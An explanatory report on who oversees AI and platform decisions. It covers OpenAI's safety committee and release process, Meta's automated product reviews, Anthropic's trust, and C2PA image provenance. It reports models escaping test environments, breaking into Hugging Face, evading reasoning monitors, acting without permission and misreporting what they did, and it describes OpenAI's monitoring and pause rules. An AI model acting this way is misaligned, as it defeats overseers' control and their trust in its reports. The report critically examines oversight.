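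The Canadian government's Bill C-34, still before Parliament in late September, would require companies to reduce the risk that their chatbots produce harmful content and to adopt protocols for conversations that involve self-harm, suicide or violence, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). None of the duties CityNews lists would require a company to tell the police about a user. The law professor Robert Diab told the Canadian Press that the bill would still make cases like this one easier to argue in court, because it would establish legal responsibilities for AI companies.

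The bill would probably cover ChatGPT. Its definition of a chatbot service includes any publicly available system "capable of" simulating a sustained human-like relationship, whatever the developer intended, according to the law firm Osler in *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?*

### Who could have checked the decision

In June 2025 nobody outside OpenAI could have reviewed its decision not to call the police, because nobody outside the company knew about it. The user could appeal the ban but had no reason to object to that decision. The people in danger did not know the account existed. OpenAI has a board committee that oversees safety, but it deals with the release of whole models. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining such safety systems are those who profit from them.

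After the shooting, outsiders obtained parts of the record. The RCMP has the conversations, but OpenAI refused the provincial government's request to see them. The Journal's reporters learned about the internal argument from people familiar with it, much as reporters had learned about Cigna's batch refusals from its internal records. The federal Canadian AI Safety Institute is reviewing OpenAI's practices.

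Bill C-34 would create a permanent auditor, the Digital Safety Commission. Companies would have to submit safety plans to the commission and publish them, setting out their risks, safeguards and evidence that the safeguards work. In *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, the cybersecurity specialist Bruno (2026) argues that the commission also needs the power and expertise to inspect that evidence, because the public cannot judge a private threshold that nobody may examine.

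An inspector who reviewed only referrals could find needless police visits but not missed warnings. Finding missed warnings would require a random sample of accounts that OpenAI had banned for violence but not referred, like the sample of refusals that the US health department's inspector general drew from Medicare Advantage insurers. Threat-assessment experts could read each file as it stood on the day of the decision, without knowing what the user did later, because the warning signs will seem obvious to anyone who knows about a shooting. The inspector could keep the files confidential and still publish how often the experts disagreed with OpenAI.

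Such a review could also settle who overruled whom, if OpenAI recorded each recommendation, who accepted or rejected it, and why. If it kept such records in June 2025, the plaintiffs can ask the court to order their release.

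## Deciding on release: OpenAI's safety committee and Meta's product reviews

OpenAI's safety committee is an oversight committee that considers whether the company should release a new model, not cases like the Tumbler Ridge account. Meta faces a smaller version of that question whenever a team wants to change Instagram, WhatsApp or Facebook. Since 2024, OpenAI has given its committee more independence and power, while Meta has moved to hand most of its product reviews to software.

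### From test results to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether a model could cause severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. A model at the "High" level makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards during development, even if nobody plans to release it.

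A decision goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model. OpenAI has chosen in advance the scores that count as warning signs. The results go into a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, decides whether the model has reached a threshold. If it is unsure, it can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to misuse the model.
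3. If the model has reached one, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways in which severe harm could happen, the protection against each, how well that protection works and how much risk remains.
4. The advisory group recommends release, asks for more tests, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes better ones.
5. Management accepts or rejects the recommendation. The final decision belongs to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated substitute, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.
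6. The Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision and can intervene.

Parts of this process favour release. The advisory group tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", and its members advise an executive they work for. OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It may do so only if the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, OpenAI announces the change, and its safeguards stay stricter than the rival's. However, employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so management would find it hard to overrule the group without colleagues noticing.

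### What the committee can stop

OpenAI's safety committee could only make recommendations to the board when it was set up in May 2024. Its leaders were Altman and three other directors, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman (Carrier Management, 2024). That September OpenAI made it an independent committee of the board, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Altman was no longer a member. Management had to brief the committee on major releases, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay one, according to The Decoder. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September 2026.

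The committee's present powers come from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The company turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation and owns 26% of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring in return for 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers from two advocacy groups, has reviewed one by one.

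Under the agreement with California, the committee belongs to the Foundation and can require changes to safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. This matters because management could otherwise take away the committee's authority by rewriting the thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the corporation's board but can observe its meetings. On safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the company's mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. The corporation must also give the Foundation the staff and resources it needs, and publish a yearly report on its progress.

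The agreement leaves the scope of "safety and security" open, and the contract that gives the committee its right of approval is not public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee could stop only a launch or also a training run, a military contract or a risky internal test.

### Releases approved, delayed and held back

The best evidence of how the committee uses its powers is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Kolter said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and had met no pushback from the company. The testimony did not establish publicly which models were delayed or what worried the committee. The committee is not known to have refused a release outright, and OpenAI has not said how many releases it has approved, so outsiders cannot calculate how often it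 objects.

The delays that the public does know about seem to have come from elsewhere.

| Model | What happened | Who is known to have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, July 2025 | OpenAI postponed it for more safety tests | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI postponed it for several weeks | OpenAI, after US officials raised security concerns |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI paused parts of its development, then released it | OpenAI's management |
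| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI dropped its planned October release | OpenAI, on its safety staff's findings |

In 2025, OpenAI delayed releasing an open-source model over safety concerns (OECD, *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2025). Anyone would have been able to download the model, so OpenAI could not have recalled it after release. In July 2026, the White House cleared GPT-5.6 after technical tests and talks with OpenAI executives, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

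GPT-6 Astra was the first real test of the rules for Critical models. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that on 7 August the company announced it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading lab to slow its own model for this reason. The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had not specified any, though it had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

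OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its newly tightened security controls. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient, and it released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the test requests that tried to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards apply when Astra fails to refuse, so the remaining 8.5% is not the final miss rate. But the announcement gives no pass mark, so readers cannot tell whether 91.5% was comfortable or marginal.

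Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards "at the moment of need". The criticism is fair, although a standard written in April 2025 might have suited an August 2026 model poorly. The more serious weakness is that OpenAI itself wrote the standard, tested the model against it and declared the result acceptable, all within four weeks and with a finished product awaiting release.

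OpenAI's pause of the GPT-6.1 Astra release is better evidence that the company will stop itself. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission and did not always tell users accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that training a model not to give up on hard tasks can also make it push past limits. Jain said GPT-6.1 had become less "lazy" but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority. Rai (2026) also reports these remarks in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

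OpenAI announced this decision the day before its annual developer conference, where a new model would have been welcome, and none of the reported faults amounted to a catastrophic ability. The decision hurt OpenAI less than it might have, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. Jain gave the public explanation, and no account describes the committee playing any part. The episode therefore shows managers listening to their own safety staff, but not whether the committee could have stopped the release if those managers had wanted to go ahead.

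### The stages before a release

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A release review could not have prevented this, because it happened during an internal evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company has since changed its monitoring, meaning the software that checks a model's actions and written reasoning. In the table, "Sol-level" means at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

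| Stage | Before the incident | Since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training by trial and reward | Monitoring focused on the largest runs | Monitoring of all runs that use tools, for Sol-level models |
| Evaluations that use tools | No general requirement, and no reasoning monitors on the evaluations in the incident | Monitoring required, for Sol-level models |
| Use by OpenAI's own staff | Monitoring of coding agents and long sessions | For Astra, monitoring of all use with tools |
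| Release | Advisory group, management and committee | The same, plus monitors that can stop a customer's task |

OpenAI's new monitoring uses small detectors to check the model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word. They pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a suspicious finding. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Because pausing is the default, the work should stop even if an engineer is tired or undecided.

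On 20 September a model that OpenAI meant to keep offline during training got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitor flagged this after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours more to stop the run, according to Mint. If the alert was in the most serious category, staff took about two hours longer than the new rule allows. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and tool use with its most powerful models until it had added further precautions.

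Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer. It told Fortune (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026) that the new measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent. OpenAI's announcement lists the incident first among its reasons for the measures.

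The committee's mandate covers development as well as release, but it is not known whether anyone told the committee about earlier escapes from test environments. OpenAI's staff had noticed as early as May that agents from separate tests were exchanging messages. After the incident, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation.

State law covers these early stages only in part. Since May 2026, OpenAI has used its published *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the law, and California can penalise the company for breaking it. The framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released to others. It covers internal use only in some cases, when the risk is that a model evades oversight. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down" version of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI describes the two as complementary and says the older Preparedness Framework goes beyond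 what the law requires. If so, OpenAI could probably break its stricter promises without being fined.

### Who informs the committee

Most of what the committee knows about a model comes from the people who built and tested it. In August the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The company replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects. They disagree about whether this still amounts to a team.

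The arrangement matters because the risks overlap. The Preparedness Framework warns that a model able to hack past monitoring could undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other danger, so someone has to notice when a cyber test result makes the biological tests less trustworthy. In OpenAI's account, that person is presumably Jain, who also has to explain the company's release decisions to the press.

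Outside tests can find problems that a company's own tests miss. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving its task in 56% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra never did, and OpenAI called it "our most aligned model to date". But Mint reported that AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out simulated attacks on the software supply chain without authorisation. The tests differ, so both results can be right, but a committee that saw only OpenAI's figures would have seen a clear improvement. OpenAI did publish some unwelcome findings of its own, including that Astra, when testers told it to try, could evade the monitors that read its reasoning.

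Employees are another source of information. In October Tomek Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee and the advisory group. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, disputes what they understood to be the reasons for their dismissals and warns that former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator, in the Hugging Face investigation. The letter gives one side of an employment dispute, and it does not show that the company dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Even so, if staff think they could lose their jobs for speaking to outsiders, the committee will hear less, whatever the company intended. The three also asked OpenAI to keep Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access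 similar to that of employees.

The committee's members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone works for them full time, and the Foundation had no chief executive as of September. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board, but Christiano does not, which appears to satisfy the requirement for a second director who serves only the Foundation.

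The Foundation's strongest tie to the company may be financial. Its stake is worth close to $200 billion, so if a halted release cut the company's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion on paper. In March it planned to give away at least $1 billion over the next year. The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

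OpenAI's board has defied the company's management before, when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later, while most of the directors who had dismissed him left. An independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety. The episode still shows that a board can have a legal power and be unable to use it when staff and investors refuse to go along.

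Kolter's testimony suggests that the committee can delay a model by a few weeks without a fight. Permanently refusing to release a finished and valuable model would be much harder, and nobody knows how it would go. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says he joined because of the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI, which he puts at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He also asks the public to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders cannot verify most of the committee's decisions.

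### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gives its outside overseers power over its board rather than its models. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. According to its prospectus, the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

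OpenAI's committee can, on paper, halt the release of a model it considers dangerous. To do the same, Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade the directors they had appointed or replace them, and the new majority would then have to instruct or replace management. The model could be released before they finished. But the trust can change who runs the company, so in a long disagreement it may have more influence than a committee that has to object to one model after another.

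It is also unclear who at Anthropic has the last word on a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to leave release decisions to the board. Frazier called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, who may therefore care about the company's mission or be reluctant to confront the founders. Going public adds shareholders who can sell when a delay disappoints them, and a falling share price puts pressure on directors, whoever appointed them.

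### Meta's instant decisions

Meta's reviews deal with more ordinary risks, such as whether a new feature exposes private information, harms children or helps false claims spread. Until 2025, people carried out nearly all of them and had to approve a change before it could reach billions of users. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) cites internal documents showing that the company planned to automate up to 90% of the reviews.

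Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually receives an "instant decision" listing the areas of risk and the requirements the team must meet. The team confirms that it has met them and launches. People still review some projects, for example when the risks are new or the team wants advice, but this is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to ask for it.

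Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told staff the aim was to "simplify decision-making". The company said publicly that it was automating only low-risk decisions, kept human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and audited the automated decisions. The documents also showed Meta considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, areas that are hard to describe as entirely low-risk. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, said automation could reduce duplicated work and was necessary for a company that wanted both speed and quality, provided people checked the system.

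Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how fast they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had turned into "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". His objection is stronger than a general distrust of AI because it would hold even if the software never misjudged the answers it received.

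Suppose a team builds a feature that suggests new contacts using location data Meta already holds. The questionnaire asks whether the feature collects new location data, and the team truthfully answers no. Nobody on the team has considered that the feature might show a violent former partner where someone now lives. The software can't assess a danger that the answers don't mention, and the team has no reason to request a manual review, so the cases that most need a human reviewer are among the least likely to get one. A reviewer who had seen a similar feature go wrong might have asked about this danger.

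Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) go further in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group. They argue that AI cannot identify new risks because it only reproduces patterns, and that a model trained on Meta's past decisions would learn the company's low standards. The first claim looks weaker now that GPT-6 Astra has found previously unknown security flaws. The second is sounder, though it depends on how Meta built the system, which the company has not explained in detail.

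They also cite an internal policy that let Meta's chatbots "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. This reflects badly on Meta, but it also weakens the case for the old reviews, because people with the right expertise and plenty of context approved a rule that most parents would reject. The process that automation replaced may have been less careful than its defenders remember. Green's approach requires evidence before an institution relies on a check, so Meta would have to test the old and automated reviews on the same past projects, including some that later caused harm.

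Meta must keep its privacy reviews because it has been under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, since 2012. The FTC strengthened the order after Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty in 2019. The company must assess and document the privacy risks of each new or changed product, and an independent assessor examines its privacy programme every two years. Meta evidently believes that an automated review can satisfy the order. The order concerns privacy, so it offers little protection against a feature that spreads false claims. Meta's Irish headquarters was to keep control of these decisions for users in the European Union.

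Meta does not seem to have published how many projects its product review software has assessed, how often the software set conditions, or how often its auditors disagreed with the software. Meta's enforcement software mistakenly removed the No Kings account in October 2026, but there is no evidence that an automated product review had approved whatever caused the error.

Audits would help, but they are weak at detecting rare disasters. Suppose the software approves 20,000 projects a year, and auditors re-examine 300 chosen at random and find no serious mistakes. Up to about 1% of the approvals, or 200 projects, could still be seriously wrong. Auditors could do better by focusing on features for children or on projects whose questionnaires mention no risks.

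### Speed, facts and outside checks

| | OpenAI's releases | Meta's product changes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 27 days for GPT-6 Astra, from first warning to launch | Instant in most cases |
| Who supplies the facts | OpenAI's researchers, with some outside testers | The product team that wants to launch |
| What an outsider can check | Published test summaries and some court testimony | Very little about any single project |

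A slow review suits OpenAI because it makes few release decisions and a mistake could do serious harm. Meta could not spend 27 days reviewing every change to a button, and most such changes are harmless. It makes sense to escalate only the unusual ones, as Meta says it does. The weakness is that the team proposing a change decides whether it is unusual. Meta could instead send human reviewers a random share of projects, along with every project that involves a sensitive subject, whatever the team thinks of the risk.

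An approval can also go out of date. Erpenbach notes in *Board Oversight of AI* that a system may keep its approval and paperwork while its role changes unnoticed, for instance after an update or when staff begin to treat its advice as the decision. OpenAI's framework requires a new review after an unexpected jump in a model's abilities or a significant change in how customers can use it. At Meta, a product team would have to recognise that its feature had changed enough to need another questionnaire.

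Outsiders can examine OpenAI's process more easily than Meta's, mainly because others have forced OpenAI to disclose information. The public learned of the committee's two formal delays from testimony in a lawsuit, and of its powers from an agreement with an attorney general, who can also hire experts at the Foundation's expense. OpenAI's published test summaries are useful, but the company may shorten them to protect trade secrets or safety. It had not published its first yearly report on its mission by September 2026. Meta's Oversight Board has no part in approving products, and the FTC's assessor reports to the regulator, not to users. Both companies could publish how many releases or changes they review, delay and refuse each year without helping attackers or competitors.

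## Signed origin records for images: the C2PA standard

Outsiders have to trust most of what OpenAI and Meta report about their own reviews. A signed origin record allows a narrow independent check. Anyone with the right software can test whether a photograph has changed since its camera signed it, without asking the photographer or the camera maker.

The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group formed in 2021. Its members include Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to TV Technology's *The AI Dilemma*. The records, known publicly as Content Credentials, can show which camera took a picture, how it was edited or which AI tool generated it.

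### How a file gets its record

C2PA uses the same two tools that can protect a bank's audit trail, the hash and the digital signature. Under C2PA's specification, a camera or program does the following:

1. It writes statements about the file, called assertions, such as the camera model and the time.
2. It computes a hash of the picture and adds that as another assertion, so the record fits only this picture.
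3. It lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs the claim with a secret key.
4. It embeds all of this in the file, along with a certificate, a document in which an issuing body vouches for whose key it is.

The viewer's software then checks the signature, and this check fails if anyone has altered the statements. It also checks that the certificate was in date, that the issuer has not revoked it, and that the issuer is on a list that C2PA maintains. Finally, it recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the record.

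Under the C2PA specification, a record is "Valid" if it is intact and the signature is good, and "Trusted" if the certificate also comes from a listed issuer. A forger can set up a certificate issuer on a laptop and sign a false record that is Valid but not Trusted, so software that shows the same tick for both would mislead people.

### One photograph, from camera to web page

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded street. An editor crops it, and the paper publishes it online.

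| Stage | What the record gains | Who signs | Which picture the new hash fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Camera details, time, a small preview | The camera | The full picture |
| Crop | A note of the crop and a link to the camera's record | The editing program | The cropped picture |
| Publication | The newspaper's statement that it published the picture | The newspaper and its software | The web version |

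C2PA's implementation guidance recommends that software write a new record at significant events, such as capture or export from an editing program, so small adjustments don't each get one.

After the crop, a reader can still check the camera's signature but not the camera's hash, because that requires the uncropped image. The reader can compare the file only with the hash in the latest record, and so has to trust the editing program's statement that it started from the camera's file. The camera's preview may still show what the editor cut, such as a film crew at the water's edge. An editor can remove the preview, but the record must then declare the removal.

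The newspaper needs its own signature because the other two signatures identify a camera and a program. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* describes a way for a named person or organisation to sign chosen statements separately.

Some newsrooms can already buy the first part of this chain. In May 2026 Canon began offering news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa a system that issues certificates and adds time-stamps. Reuters tested two Canon cameras beforehand and found that they produced the records reliably in normal operation, but it did not test whether they could resist someone trying to cheat.

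### What a valid signature leaves open

If the flood picture passes every check, the reader knows that the holder of a certain key signed these statements about this file and that nobody has since changed the parts the hash covers, but not whether the statements are true. By design, C2PA's specification does not classify records as "good" or "bad".

A picture with a perfect origin record could still show actors on a flooded film set. The caption could name the wrong town, or the photographer could have set the camera's clock back a year. Canon warns that the capture time comes from that clock and may not be exact. A trusted time-stamp, in which an outside service signs the hash along with its own time, proves only that the record existed by then. A signature also cannot show whether the newspaper had the right to use the picture or whether the crop was fair to the people in it.

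Camera makers can close some of these gaps. On 2 December 2026 Sony launched Camera Verify, a paid service that checks whether the camera photographed a real three-dimensional subject, according to Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service*. This should make it harder to pass off a photograph of a screen as a photograph of a real scene, but it would not detect a scene staged with actors on a film set, who are also three-dimensional.

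### The Nikon Z6III

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025, with firmware version 2.00. The Nikon Authenticity Service was meant to protect news organisations and photographers from "AI-generated misinformation and fabricated images". Within about a week, Adam Horshack, who owned two of the cameras, had made one sign a picture it had not taken.

PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) described how Horshack got the Nikon to sign a picture taken with another camera. He made a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" and photographed it with a camera that had no signing function. He then moved the memory card to the Nikon and chose the multiple-exposure mode, which overlays one picture on another. He selected the existing photograph as the first exposure and took the second with the lens cap on. The black frame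 added nothing, so the Nikon saved a copy of the first picture and signed it as its own.

The signed file passed the public checking tool of the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes the standard, according to Videomaker's *Nikon announces temporary suspension of its Authenticity Service*. The tool worked correctly, since the key was Nikon's, the certificate was valid and the hash matched the file. Horshack had broken no cryptography. The camera's software had recorded a false origin for the picture, and the signature covered that record.

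The first forgery was a photograph of a graphic, but Horshack's next one bypassed the lens. He converted an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane to Nikon's raw file format, and the signing camera accepted it as an exposure and signed an exact digital copy, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

Nikon's notices confirm the failure but explain little, so the technical details come from Horshack's demonstrations. In its public notice, reprinted in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025), Nikon apologised for "an issue" and suspended the service without naming the fault. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) dated the suspension to 5 September and described the cause as "almost certainly" the multiple-exposure mode. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon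 sent out a new notice* reported a later email to registered users, in which Nikon said it had confirmed the fault on 4 September and would revoke every certificate it had issued.

### Why withdrawing the certificates was not enough

Suspending the service stopped new users from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one and did not reconnect to Nikon's cloud kept signing images, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. Nikon also switched off its own online signature checks, but other checking sites continued to accept the false pictures, heise online's *Photo news* reported.

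Revoking a certificate withdraws trust from every picture signed with it, including the genuine ones, because the signature doesn't distinguish them from the forgeries. Revocation also works only if the viewer's software checks for it.

Time-stamps can make revoking a certificate less effective. The Content Authenticity Initiative explains that a time-stamp lets software confirm that a signature dates from when the certificate was valid, even if the issuer has since revoked it. This makes sense for an archive, since a newspaper's 2026 photographs should not all fail in 2036 because their certificates have expired. But it is the wrong rule for a camera that was faulty from the first day, because a forgery signed and time-stamped before Nikon's revocation would still pass.

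Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found related weaknesses in the standard itself. They analysed version 2.2 and some of the software that checks records. Programs that followed the rules accepted records signed with certificates known to be compromised, and different programs gave different answers. The rules also let a record exclude part of the file from the hash, and the researchers showed that someone could alter that part undetected. C2PA adopted some of their proposed fixes in version 2.3.

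Golaszewski and colleagues also criticised the programme that decides which products count as conforming. C2PA says the programme vets products against "stringent technical and security requirements", but the researchers examined an early version and found that it certified products without technical review or defined requirements. If that is still the case, certification is weak evidence that a camera is free of faults like Nikon's. A better specification alone would not have caught that fault either, because, according to C2PA (2025), the standard defines how to make and check a record but not how a manufacturer implements it.

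More than a year after the suspension, What Digital Camera's *Nikon Z6 lll gets shooting boost* listed changes to remote shooting, autofocus and exposure in the Z6III's firmware 2.01, but none to signing.

### Do platforms keep and show the records?

Most people see news pictures on social media, where an origin record helps only if the platform keeps and shows it. Journalists have tested whether platforms do both.

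In 2025 The Washington Post generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials naming OpenAI, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. None kept the record or let users see it, and only YouTube gave any sign that the video was artificial, according to the AI Incident Database, which reproduces the article. The test used only one video, but a platform that removes records by default would presumably also remove them from other uploads, including a newspaper's genuine footage.

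Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested labels instead. Over three weeks in 2025 it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. It repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 new items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and Indicator reported these results:

| Platform | Share of AI items labelled, March 2026 |
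|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram did better than in 2025. Even the best two missed a third of the AI content. These were easy cases, because Indicator used well-known tools and didn't try to hide where the files came from. Indicator posted only AI content, so the audits don't measure how often platforms wrongly label genuine photographs. The audits also tested more than C2PA, since a platform can recognise AI content by other marks.

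Some of the misses happened because companies write and read different marks. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for news organisations, examined Indicator's examples and found that Meta AI marked its images in an ordinary metadata field, which Instagram sometimes recognised but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. OpenAI and Google both used C2PA, yet Pinterest recognised only OpenAI's version. IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lack only the will. The Pinterest example suggests that companies also need to test their systems with one another's files.

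Platforms can also read a record correctly and show viewers nothing. YouTube adds a disclosure based on Content Credentials when they indicate that AI made the entire video. A real street clip with one AI-generated person added would not meet that condition, though the uploader could still disclose the edit.

TikTok says it has labelled more than 3 billion videos, according to *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026). Calculating the share of AI videos it missed would also require the total number of AI videos on TikTok.

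### Why a missing record proves nothing

A picture can lack an origin record because the camera does not write one, an editing program dropped it, a platform removed it, somebody took a screenshot, or a forger deleted it on purpose. None of these leaves a trace that distinguishes it from the others.

People who treat a missing record as a sign of forgery could be wrong most of the time. Suppose, as an invented example, that 900 of 1,000 pictures are genuine and 100 are AI-generated, and that 2% of the genuine ones and a third of the AI ones arrive with a readable record. Then 882 genuine pictures and about 67 AI pictures have no record, and anyone who called all of these fake would be wrong about 93% of them.

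It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and find the absence of an AI label mildly reassuring. In this example, only 7% of the pictures without a record are AI-generated, compared with 10% of all pictures. But the AI pictures that have a record come from people who did not mind being identified. Anyone trying to deceive would remove the record, so their picture would be among the 67 AI pictures without one.

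The C2PA specification offers a partial remedy when a platform removes an image's origin record. The publisher can store a copy of the record in a database and link it to the image with an invisible watermark or a fingerprint that similar-looking copies share. Software can then use either one to find the record. Because the match is approximate, it can lead a reader back to the original but cannot prove that the copy is unaltered.

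### The EU's marking rule

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026). The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The regulation that postponed the human-oversight rules to 2027 and 2028 gave systems already on the market only four more months, until 2 December 2026. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) confirms that this transitional period is over.

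According to Potter Clarkson's *EU AI Act Article 50*, systems are exempt if they only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied. Cropping the flood picture would not trigger the duty, but using a generative tool to add water to a dry street probably would.

The AI Act does not require C2PA. In June 2026 the Commission published a voluntary code that combines digitally signed metadata with other marks, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), and about 190 companies and organisations had signed it by the end of July. Signatories can rely on the code's measures to demonstrate compliance. Others must show that their own method meets the law, as Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains.

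Article 50(2) should reduce the amount of AI output that is unmarked from the start, since companies that provide AI systems can no longer lawfully leave it that way. It does less about what happens to a file afterwards, because it doesn't bind the social networks that receive it. Professional users who publish deepfakes have a separate duty to disclose them, but a person set on deceiving the public will ignore it.

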